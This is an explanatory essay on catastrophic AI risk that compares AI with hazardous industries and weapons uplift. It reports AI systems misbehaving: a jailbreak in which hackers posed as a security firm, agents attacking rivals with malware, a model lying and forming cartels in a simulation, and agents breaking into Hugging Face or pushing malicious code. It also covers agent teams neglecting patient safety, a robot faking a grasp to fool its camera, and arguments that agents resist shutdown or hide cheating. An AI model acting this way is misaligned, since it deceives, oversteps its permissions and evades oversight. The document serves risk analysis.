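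People who doubt that AI could help a terrorist often point to tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes only with practice. The participants' opinions fit this view, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than the AI group rated any single model. But in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found that the AI had often given bad advice. With colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and at RAND, they went through the chats and notebooks for one task, which involved a design problem followed by work at the bench. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as solving the design problem. According to the notebooks, only 29 had used a design and method that could have worked, and 12 of them finished the task. The success rate at the bench may therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than 21%.

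That estimate may be too generous, because people who chose the right design may also have been better with their hands. Still, it means that better advice could have helped. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by another SecureBio group (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), warns that security experts rely too much on attackers' lack of laboratory experience.

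Britain's AI Security Institute has reported larger effects. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible procedure for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. The institute also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. A pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), compared beginners with and without AI, but it was too small to be conclusive.

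AI helps more when people can do the whole task on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, points out that this was a rise from 5% to 17%, so even novices with AI usually got the answer wrong. But novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four sets of problems that experts had also tried. The models often scored higher when they worked alone than when a novice was using them, which suggests people will get more out of the same models as they learn to use them.

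Trials like these measure only the middle factor in the formula, not how many people would attempt an attack or how many would die. They are also easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. But an attacker could spend years on the work and wouldn't have to start as a beginner.

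### Trained scientists

A trained biologist starts much closer to success than a novice, so modest help from AI could make more difference to the biologist. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that experts mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, while scientists from neighbouring fields can use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Much of the recent evidence comes from AI companies testing their own products.

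In June 2026 Anthropic published results for its model Claude Mythos 5, mostly from a version without safeguards. Five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled AI user, used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack on paper. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. In a similar chemistry exercise, seven chemists with AI did better than three with only the internet, but ten people are too few to show how much better.

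The results were more striking in a benign exercise, in which pairs made up of a biologist and an AI expert had 16 hours to work out how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Two of the three pairs with a general biologist outscored all three pairs with a specialist in plant disease. Anthropic repeated the exercise with the next model, Mythos 5.1, and the specialists came out slightly ahead, according to that model's *System Card* (2026).

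The biologists who tried to plan attacks with Mythos 5.1 gave it a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. One chemist gave it zero. The model tended to present optimistic plans and guessed at some figures. Experts often caught these errors, but people who knew less carried them forward. Because there was no control group, the scores show how much help the experts thought they were getting, but not how much the model raised their chances of success.

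Anthropic concluded that the model might significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and applied safeguards on that assumption. It judged that the model could not replace the rare specialists a team would need to develop a new weapon.

### Cyberattacks

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, describes how hackers used the company's model Claude against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic believed the hackers were working for the Chinese state. The hackers got round Claude's safeguards partly by posing as a security firm testing its clients' defences.

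Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as secret. Some security researchers complained that the company had published too little technical detail for them to check its account.

State hackers could break into companies long before they had AI. Here, AI probably increased the number of attempts a small team could make more than the chance that any one attempt would succeed. The case shows that AI can do most of the labour of a real attack, but nobody knows how the same group would have done without Claude, so we can't measure the uplift.

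### Restricted release

In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including every major operating system and web browser. The company kept the model from the public and gave it to selected partners so they could repair their software first, an arrangement called Project Glasswing. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observed that no company had initially withheld a model from all public use since OpenAI did so with GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI had acted out of general caution about a model that proved harmless, whereas Anthropic already had a list of flaws that attackers could exploit.

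Anthropic has since released its most capable models in two forms with identical weights. Anyone can use Fable, which has filters that block risky work in biology and computer security. Mythos has looser filters, and only vetted people and organisations can use it.

The filters also interfere with harmless work. When Fable 5 came out, a less capable model answered almost every biology question in its place, including everyday ones about symptoms or test results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that cut these switches by about 85%. Vetting also doesn't prevent theft. In June Anthropic acknowledged that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of obtaining the unprotected model, for example by stealing its weights.

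### Attack and defence

A program's owners can use AI to find flaws before an attacker does, and also to prove that certain flaws are absent. Programmers normally test software on a limited number of examples. With formal verification, they prove mathematically that it will behave as specified on every input the proof covers, and a computer checks the proof. This used to take experts so long that few people attempted it. The proof for one small operating-system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years.

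In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use). In some cases it first fixed bugs it had found. Such a proof covers only the stated property, often only for inputs up to a certain size, and it won't stop an employee from giving away a password. But if a proof rules out a type of flaw, even a much more capable AI cannot find a flaw of that type in the code the proof covers.

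Any estimate of AI's effect on cyberattacks has to include what defenders do with it. Suppose AI raises attackers' chance of breaking into a hospital's network from 2% to 6%, but the hospital's suppliers use AI to repair enough flaws to halve that chance to 3%. The net rise is one percentage point, but a study that gave AI only to the attackers would find a rise of four.

Defenders have an advantage because they can search their own code for flaws before they publish it. But a repair helps only those who install it, and a hospital may run a scanner for years on software that nobody updates. Restricting the release of an AI model gives defenders a head start, which helps most if they use it to get repairs installed. A similar head start would achieve less in biology, because vaccines take longer than software repairs.

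### Open-weight models and marginal risk

The head start ends when somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable model. People have disagreed for years about whether developers should be free to do this. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued that critics of open models should look at marginal risk, meaning the harm a model adds to what people could already do with existing tools such as search engines and closed models. If a library book already explains how to do something dangerous, a model that repeats the explanation adds little risk. They found that most studies of misuse had not made this comparison.

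How much an open model adds to the harm people can do depends on what it is compared with. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, about 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting potentially dangerous information from AI models despite their safeguards. An open model of similar ability would have added little to that. But as companies improve the filters on their closed models, the marginal risk of an open model without filters can rise even if the model itself stays the same.

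Critics reply that the baseline shifts with each release. Suppose an attacker's chance of success is a tenth higher with each new open model than with the one before. No single release looks important compared with its predecessor, but after ten releases the chance is about 2.6 times what it was at the start (1.1¹⁰). One remedy is to compare each model with what people could do at a fixed date before any of the releases.

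A mistake about an open model is also harder to correct than one about a closed model, because nobody can recall published weights, whereas a company can tighten a closed model's filters the same day. The trial by Hong and colleagues is a reason to take this seriously, because later users may get more out of a model than the first testers did.

Marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what is already available, is a sensible test for a single release but a poor one for a policy that covers all releases. Defenders of open models are right that if several comparable models are already public, withholding one more protects nobody. But every developer can make the same argument, and together they may release something that none of them would have wanted to release first.

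### A survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on how likely various harms from AI were. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. This reduces the influence of famous experts and clears up some misunderstandings. The survey had three rounds in late 2025 and covered 24 risks. Experts rated the ones they knew about.

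For each risk, the experts estimated the probability of five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or comparable damage to society. They made one set of estimates assuming that governments and companies would carry on as before, and another assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective precautions.

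| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changes | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that can do things such as deceive people, design weapons, hack computers or spread copies of themselves, whether the harm comes from misuse or from an accident. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers only deliberate use by people. The two overlap, so one cannot add their percentages. Both had an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied with competition for the highest of all the risks. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, 27% included weapons and cyberattacks and 22% included dangerous capabilities.

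The definition of catastrophe behind the 21% estimate for the next five years covers more than mass death. Single hurricanes have cost more than $100 billion. In earlier tournaments that defined a catastrophe as around 800 million deaths, forecasters gave probabilities of between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as measured frequencies. The survey left the details of precautions open, so the experts may have had different ones in mind. They estimated how likely a catastrophe was, but not how much of the harm from weapons and cyberattacks people could have done without AI.

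## Is an AI system like a hazardous industrial plant?

An AI system can also do harm that nobody intends, much as a nuclear power station or a chemical plant can. Researchers have studied accidents at such plants for decades but still disagree about whether careful management can prevent the worst ones.

### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, stopped working. The steam generators carry heat away from the reactor, so automatic systems shut down the turbine and then the reactor itself. Pressure in the cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to lower it. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it as steam for more than two hours.

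According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, instruments in the control room indicated that the valve was closed. The operators had no gauge for the water around the core, because the vessel that held it was normally full, so they relied on the level in the pressurizer, a connected tank, which looked high enough. When the coolant pumps began to vibrate, the operators switched them off. They also cut back the emergency cooling water to keep it from filling the pressurizer completely. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and without enough water about half the core melted. Very little radioactivity escaped. The average extra dose for the 2 million people in the area was about a sixth of that from a chest X-ray.

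In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory of system accidents, Perrow traces the meltdown to four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them. Together, the four produced correct but misleading readings, and the response the operators had learned in training made matters worse. The whole core might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not worked out what was wrong.

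### Complexity and coupling

Perrow concluded that plants that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling will have such accidents sooner or later, however hard people try to avoid them. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot directly see. For example, a chemical plant may use waste heat from one process to warm another, so that a fault in the first causes a puzzling reading in the second. Tight coupling means that steps follow each other so quickly, and in such a fixed order, that a failure spreads before anyone can stop it.

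| | Simple interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, railways | Nuclear power stations, chemical plants, aircraft |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, most manufacturing | Universities |

A university is complex, but if a lecturer falls ill, a colleague can take the class. A dam has no such slack, but engineers can usually understand why one fails.

Engineers usually protect against unreliable parts by adding spares, alarms and automatic cut-offs. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow warned that such precautions add complexity and may create new kinds of accident. They can also make people overconfident. Each joint in the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets had a second rubber seal behind the first. In 1986, managers approved a launch in cold weather partly because they trusted the second seal to hold if the first failed. But the first seal's failure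 caused the second to fail too, and seven astronauts died.

Most accidents are simpler than Three Mile Island. Perrow distinguishes system accidents from the far more common ones in which a part breaks or people make avoidable mistakes, often under pressure to produce more. Perrow counts even some famous disasters among these ordinary accidents, including Chernobyl and the 1984 gas leak that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Many accidents with AI are therefore likely to have ordinary causes too, such as a missed test or a deadline.

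### High-reliability organisations

Jets take off and land on the short, crowded deck of an aircraft carrier with few serious accidents. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers studied how carriers, air traffic control and similar operations avoided accidents, and called them high-reliability organisations. Their staff worry about small problems, learn from mistakes, check each other's work and leave urgent decisions to whoever knows most. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier can call off a landing.

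This research suggests that good organisation can prevent the accidents Perrow thought inevitable. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the record of American nuclear weapons, found many alarming near misses, and sided with Perrow. But no accident has ever caused a nuclear explosion, so an optimist can read the same record as a success.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), criticised both Perrow and the rival researchers. Perrow's chart predicts the wrong accident rates. It puts commercial aircraft among the most dangerous systems, though they are very safe, and it puts mining low, though mining has historically been very dangerous. The rival researchers had picked organisations with good records and assumed that their habits explained the records. These organisations also had unusual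 advantages, since their staff understood the technology almost completely, the technology changed slowly, and safety was a large part of the job. Air traffic control is also loosely coupled by design, since controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake.

AI companies have few of these advantages. Their engineers cannot fully explain how a model works, and the companies replace models every few months while competing with rivals who do the same. They could still copy some habits, such as letting any employee stop an experiment, but stopping an AI system can itself do harm. Someone who stops an AI agent halfway through moving a hospital's records may leave half of them missing, whereas a sailor who calls off a carrier landing almost always leaves the aircraft in a safe state.

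Leveson and colleagues also think both sides wrongly assume that accidents begin with broken parts. In 1999 the Mars Polar Lander crashed although every part worked as specified. The software treated a brief, normal signal from the unfolding legs as contact with the ground and shut the engines down too early. Safety is therefore a property of the whole system, and checking each part separately can't ensure it. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) draws seven lessons for AI from this branch of engineering.

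### Perrow's theory applied to AI

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, argued that many uses of AI may be even more prone to system accidents than nuclear power or aviation. AI systems are opaque, and when they trade shares or defend computer networks they act too fast for a person to intervene. Safety features such as automatic shut-offs add parts that can fail unnoticed, and people who trust them may stop paying attention. Competition encourages companies to release systems before testing them properly. Maas made an exception for slow decisions, such as prison sentencing, because people have time to spot an error before acting on it.

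Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, agreed that AI is complex but thought it was not yet tightly coupled, because few systems fed one model's output into another. They expected this to change. They also added two properties to Perrow's. The first is that AI is widely available, so failures can begin anywhere in the world, whereas few people can build a reactor. The second is that AI is incomplete, meaning it works only up to a certain level of accuracy and may fail in unfamiliar conditions. They asked whether anyone would accept a nuclear plant that worked correctly 80% of the time.

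Their description of coupling is now out of date, because agents routinely hand work to other agents and act on the results. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes an experiment in which Anthropic told several agents working on the same code to translate it into different programming languages. Each instruction was harmless by itself, but together they set the agents against each other, and some attacked their rivals with self-replicating malware.

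Anderson also gives an example of a safety measure that backfired. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude to resist manipulation by hostile agents. In a simulated business competition, that version lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic blamed the combination of this training and some business training, and the behaviour disappeared when it left out both. The fault occurred in a simulation and Anthropic found it, but it is close to what Perrow and Maas had predicted about precautions.

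Agents that share a model can also fail together. If something on a popular website makes one copy misbehave, every copy that visits the site may do the same. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, and spare parts don't protect against it if they all have the same flaw. How far bad behaviour can spread between agents is uncertain. Anderson cites an experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues in which the spread was easy to contain, but suspects that such experiments miss the ideas most likely to spread.

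Perrow's later work offers a reason for hope. Many people feared that computers would fail all over the world on 1 January 2000, when two-digit years rolled over to 00. Programmers fixed many of the faults beforehand, and the remaining failures stayed isolated. Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought.

Coupling is also partly a choice. Leveson and colleagues point out that reactors with the same physics can have very different designs. Similarly, a company can let an AI agent send payments at once or hold each payment for an hour. Bianchi and colleagues suggest a screen that asks the user to confirm an action. This creates some slack only if people read the screen, and a user who approves 200 actions a day probably won't. Delays and confirmations also remove some of the speed companies were paying for. Perrow's theory therefore describes a danger in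 how people connect AI systems more than a fixed property of AI.

### Teams of AI agents

In *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that a group of agents can act against the values their developer trained into each of them. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams*.

In one of their tasks, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had 400 patient records to work from, and the researchers then ran the finished program on another 100, of which 28 were sepsis cases. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of the cases and to spend at most $1,000 per patient on average. Nobody could do both, because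 catching 27 of the 28 means treating at least 27 people:

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 per patient

The agents therefore had to choose between lives and money. In some runs a single agent did the whole job. In others a project manager split it into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders, all running on the same model. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Anthropic models.

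With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles that would attract readers without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. More capable models didn't consistently do better. A developer who tests a model alone, or in a team on one task, therefore learns little about how a team will behave on another.

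The researchers had another AI model read the records of each run. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real patient records, less likely to notice that it missed patients, and less likely to act if they did notice. Some decided the repair was another agent's job. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, as when bystanders each wait for somebody else to help. Averaged over all five models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team on the sepsis task. When the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to 4 points.

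That calculation is suggestive, but the researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them at random, so something else may have caused part of the difference. In the news task, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, a share that could be due to chance.

Adding reviewers to check each coder's work made little difference, even when they were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not help either, and a group chat helped only some teams. The best arrangement put one coder in charge of safety, with permission to change any part of the program, and had the manager write a document on the safety requirements before dividing up the work. On the sepsis task, this raised the average score by 32 points over the ordinary team. The safety lead alone added 26 points, and the document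 alone added 15.

The researchers also had teams write consulting proposals, some for dubious clients, such as one who wanted to evade sanctions. Teams wrote clearly less ethical proposals than a single agent did when both used Opus 4.1, an older model, but the gap was smaller with most of the other models. Including an independent ethics lead helped again.

This is good evidence for Leveson's view that safety is a property of the whole system, since the coders mostly did what the manager asked. It is also evidence against relying on extra checkers, perhaps because a reviewer running on the same model has the same blind spots. But all five models were Anthropic's, and the tasks forced a choice between safety and another goal. A higher safety score on the sepsis task also meant treating more people, at a higher cost. The experiment shows that working in a team changes the choice, but it doesn't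 show how often real teams face such a choice.

### Failure rates

A nuclear operator can't wait for meltdowns to learn how often they happen, so engineers calculate the rate. They list the events that could start an accident and multiply the frequency of each by the chance that every safeguard against it fails. Suppose that a pump stops once in ten years, the backup fails one time in 100, and a second backup fails one time in 1,000:

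1/10 × 1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1 in a million per year

Adding up the frequencies of all such chains gives the core-damage frequency, the expected number of times per year that a reactor's core is badly damaged. But the multiplication assumes that the backups fail independently. If one basement flood can disable both, the second may fail one time in 100 when the first has failed, which would make the true rate ten times the calculated one.

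A common target for existing reactors is no more than one core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years (the number of reactors multiplied by the years each has run). For new designs it is often one in 100,000. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Multiplying gives the number of accidents to expect:

20,000 × 1/10,000 = 2

20,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.2

The record includes three famous accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. If the true rate were one in 10,000, the chance of three or more would be about one in three, which is consistent with the record. If it were one in 100,000, the chance would be only about one in 900. The count could be higher if it included each of the three cores that melted at Fukushima, after one tsunami knocked out the power for their cooling, and the smaller meltdowns at several early or experimental reactors.

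In *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, Raju (2014) did a fuller calculation and found that the accident record rules out the industry's figures with very high confidence. Some NRC officials thought such comparisons were too simple. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) replied to the critics for the agency in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, stressing that reactors differ and that serious accidents are too rare to provide much data. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) take a middle position in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*. They consider the industry's calculations weakest as estimates of overall risk, and would check them against the record of precursors, which are events that could have led to a meltdown.

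Even so, both sides in this argument can count reactor-years, whereas AI has no agreed unit of exposure. Suppose a company's agents wrongly delete customers' files ten times in a month while carrying out a million tasks for 50,000 customers. That is one accident per 100,000 tasks, or one per 5,000 customers. The next month, a new model does the same work in half as many tasks, each twice as long, and again makes ten wrongful deletions. The rate per task has doubled, although the customers are as safe as before.

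Even with an agreed unit, the risk would be hard to estimate. A reactor may run for 40 years with much the same design, while a model may be obsolete in six months, before anyone has gathered a useful record. A million tasks done by copies of one model also provide much less evidence than a million independent trials. If a certain kind of message makes the model misbehave, and none of the tasks included one, the clean record is no evidence of how the model would respond to it. Companies can still estimate the rate of common faults, such as invented facts, but they cannot multiply these rates to find the chance of a disaster, because they don't know which faults would combine to cause one.

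### Incident reporting

Eighteen months before Three Mile Island, the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators had also cut back the emergency water. They found the valve in time, but the lesson never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. After the meltdown, the NRC required plants to report significant events immediately to an operations centre staffed day and night. The industry set up its own inspection body, and plants began to collect and share their operating experience. The NRC also keeps at least two inspectors at each plant.

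Aviation has gone further in collecting reports of near misses. American pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to a system run by NASA, and in return they usually escape a penalty for unintentional violations. Investigators also look for the causes of each crash and publish what they find. *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, in Issues in Science and Technology, credits the lessons from these reports and investigations with much of the improvement in air safety.

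Near misses matter because a fault usually causes a disaster only when there is also bad luck. According to Perrow, the US government counted 17 chemical releases over 20 years that could have been as deadly as Bhopal but weren't, because the wind was right or few people lived nearby. Safety inspectors who counted only deaths would have missed nearly all of the danger.

AI companies could report incidents in the same way, and Ortega's proposal for compulsory reports is modelled on these industries. Two difficulties are specific to AI. Maas points out that nobody may know what a near miss looks like in an opaque system, whereas anyone who finds a stuck valve can see the problem. A detailed report may also reveal how a company's model works. Neither difficulty is a reason not to report obvious cases, such as an agent that got into a computer it had no permission to use.

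### Safety cases

Regulators can tell a plant's operator which valves to fit, or they can make the operator prove that the plant is safe. Britain adopted the second approach for offshore oil and gas after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator must submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place.

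A safety case for a chlorine store might begin with the claim that the risk to the neighbours is as low as is reasonably practicable. To support that claim, the operator must show that it has found all the ways the gas could escape, that there is a barrier against each, and that the barriers work. Each of these points needs evidence, such as inspection records, failure rates and drill results. A regulator can then challenge the weakest part of the argument. An operator that changes the plant must check whether the argument still holds.

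Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues adapted the method to AI in *Safety Cases* (2024). They describe four kinds of argument that a developer could use:

- Inability: the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- Control: it might be able to, but monitoring and limits on access would stop it.
- Trustworthiness: it could cause a catastrophe but will reliably behave well.
- Deference: other AI advisers, which people have good reason to trust, judge it safe.

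A model's inability to cause harm is the easiest claim to test, but it becomes harder to argue as models improve. Even the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was too small to rule out substantial uplift. Control doesn't depend on the model behaving well, but testing it requires somebody to try hard to defeat the monitoring. Trustworthiness is the hardest to show, because no test can cover every situation. Anderson warns that some arguments for trustworthiness rest on evidence that current models have no lasting hidden goals. An agent without such goals may still misbehave when something in its surroundings triggers it, and thousands of its copies may do the same.

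The agent-team results point to another gap in the safety argument. Showing that one agent is safe doesn't show that nine of them are safe together, just as a safe valve doesn't make a safe refinery. The developer may not know how a customer will combine the agents, and with an open-weight model it may not even know who the customer is. The deployer would therefore have to supply some of the argument.

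A safety case can also be worthless. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft that had one caught fire over Afghanistan, and 14 people died. The official inquiry found that the safety case's writers had assumed the Nimrod was safe and treated the work as paperwork. Perrow mentions the sociologist Lee Clarke's term "fantasy documents" for plans that organisations draw up for disasters they have never experienced, such as the evacuation of Long Island after a meltdown. An AI company that writes about catastrophes nobody has seen could easily produce one too. Safety cases are still worth borrowing because they oblige a company to state its assumptions where outsiders can challenge them, but this requires an outsider with the expertise to do so and the power to reject the safety case.

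### Inherent safety

In 1974 a cloud of flammable vapour exploded at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, and killed 28 people. Most of the industry responded with better safeguards, but Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, asked why the plant had to hold so much flammable liquid. Kletz titled a 1978 article *What You Don't Have, Can't Leak*. A plant can use less of a dangerous material, replace it with a safer one, keep it at a lower temperature or pressure, or simplify the process so that people make fewer mistakes. For instance, a waterworks that disinfects with ultraviolet light may need no tank of chlorine gas.

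Leveson and colleagues consider removing hazards the most effective method, and usually the cheapest. Removing them also avoids part of Perrow's objection to safety devices, because a tank that has been removed cannot interact with anything.

The closest AI counterpart is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. O'Brien and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They removed texts related to biological weapons from the training data and trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. These models knew much less about the filtered subjects than unfiltered models did, and performed about as well on unrelated ones. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. Filtering matters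 most for open-weight models, because anyone can strip ordinary safeguards from them.

But the filtered models could still use the missing information when a prompt or search tool supplied it. An empty tank has to be refilled by lorry, whereas an agent with web access can look things up in seconds. Filtering also removes knowledge that honest biologists need, and a very capable model might work out some of what it never read. Filtering is a better defence for a less capable model run offline than for a leading model connected to the internet.

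In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose removing an AI system's goals and its ability to act. Their "Scientist AI" would only explain observations and estimate probabilities. Companies could use it for research, or to judge whether an agent's next step was too dangerous to allow. Without goals, it would have no reason to deceive anyone or resist being switched off. But somebody could easily undo the design by writing a program that repeatedly asks the system which action would most probably achieve a goal, and then takes that action. The result would be something close to an agent. Companies also have a commercial reason to build agents, because customers pay for systems that can act.

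More modest steps also follow Kletz's idea. An agent that only has to read a calendar doesn't need permission to delete appointments, and a company that wants to sort its post can use a small model that does nothing else. These measures need no new science, but they give up some of the flexibility that makes general-purpose AI attractive.

### Danger without a fixed site

A chemical plant is in one place, so officials can inspect it, keep houses away from it and draw up an evacuation plan. An AI model may run in several countries at once, and an open-weight model may run on computers that nobody has listed. A flaw in a model is also present in every copy from the first day, whereas a cracked weld endangers only one plant. But a company that runs all the copies itself can repair them in an afternoon, while a manufacturer of pressure vessels cannot repair all of its vessels that quickly.

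Engineers also understand their materials far better than AI developers understand their models. An engineer can estimate the pressure a vessel will bear from the thickness and strength of its steel, even before anyone builds it. Developers have no comparable theory for predicting from a model's weights what it will do in a new situation, so they depend on tests, which can mislead them. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, gives the example of a simulated robot that people were training to grasp an object. The robot learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp the object.

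Korzekwa's main objection is that many proposed rules assume a company builds an AI system, tests it, and then either releases it or sends it back for more work. That sequence suits cars, because faulty brakes endanger few people until the car is on the road. But a capable AI system may do harm while its developer is still training or testing it, particularly if it can reach the internet. In 2023 this was largely a forecast, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Anderson also reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5, in a cybersecurity test by Britain's AI Security Institute, pressed the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code.

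The owner of a chemical plant knows when it becomes hazardous, because the owner decides when the first chlorine is delivered. The developer of an AI system may not notice when it becomes capable of breaking into other computers, because that ability can emerge during training for another purpose. An inspection just before release would come too late. Nuclear regulation is a better model in this respect, since American reactors need a permit before construction begins. The equivalent for AI would be to check the security of the computers before a large training run and to test the model repeatedly during it.

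## What changes when the machine can pursue goals of its own?

An AI agent searches for ways to finish a task, and if a safeguard blocks it, the agent may treat getting around the safeguard as another step. Bombs and reactors do not do this, so engineers can test their safeguards against heat, pressure and human error, and expect them to still work a year later if conditions stay the same.

An AI's "own" goals can mean two things. An agent may carry out an assigned task by means that nobody wanted, like a removal man who empties a flat by throwing the furniture out of the window. Or it may have a lasting aim that nobody gave it, and serve that aim whatever task it is doing. There is much less evidence for lasting aims. In both cases a goal is an outcome that the system's actions steer towards, and an agent can have one without feeling anything.

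### The argument from instrumental goals

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that capable AIs with very different goals would all gather resources, stop people from changing their goals and avoid being switched off. Philosophers call these instrumental goals because they help achieve almost any other goal. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. It has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if nobody programmed a survival instinct into it, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off.

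A toy example shows why this might hold for most goals. Suppose an agent comes to a fork. One path ends with somebody switching it off, and the other leads on to nine other possible outcomes. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be the one that best serves the agent's goal, the chance that it does better by staying on is:

9/10 = 90%

With 999 outcomes on the second path, the chance is 99.9%. Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021).

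The calculation assumes that the agent always chooses the best path and that its goal is chosen at random. Developers don't pick goals at random, and they can train a model to accept being switched off. Gathering resources also takes effort, so an agent with a simple task, such as booking a restaurant table, has little reason to acquire more computing power. The argument is stronger for hard tasks with plenty of time and no obvious solution.

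If a machine can pursue goals of its own, several precautions that work in industry are undermined. An agent that gains from more access has a reason to look for passwords, and one that would be penalised for cheating has a reason to hide it. An agent that can recognise a test may behave well only until the test is over, whereas a pressure vessel does not change its behaviour because it is being inspected.

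### Yudkowsky and Soares on nuclear reactors

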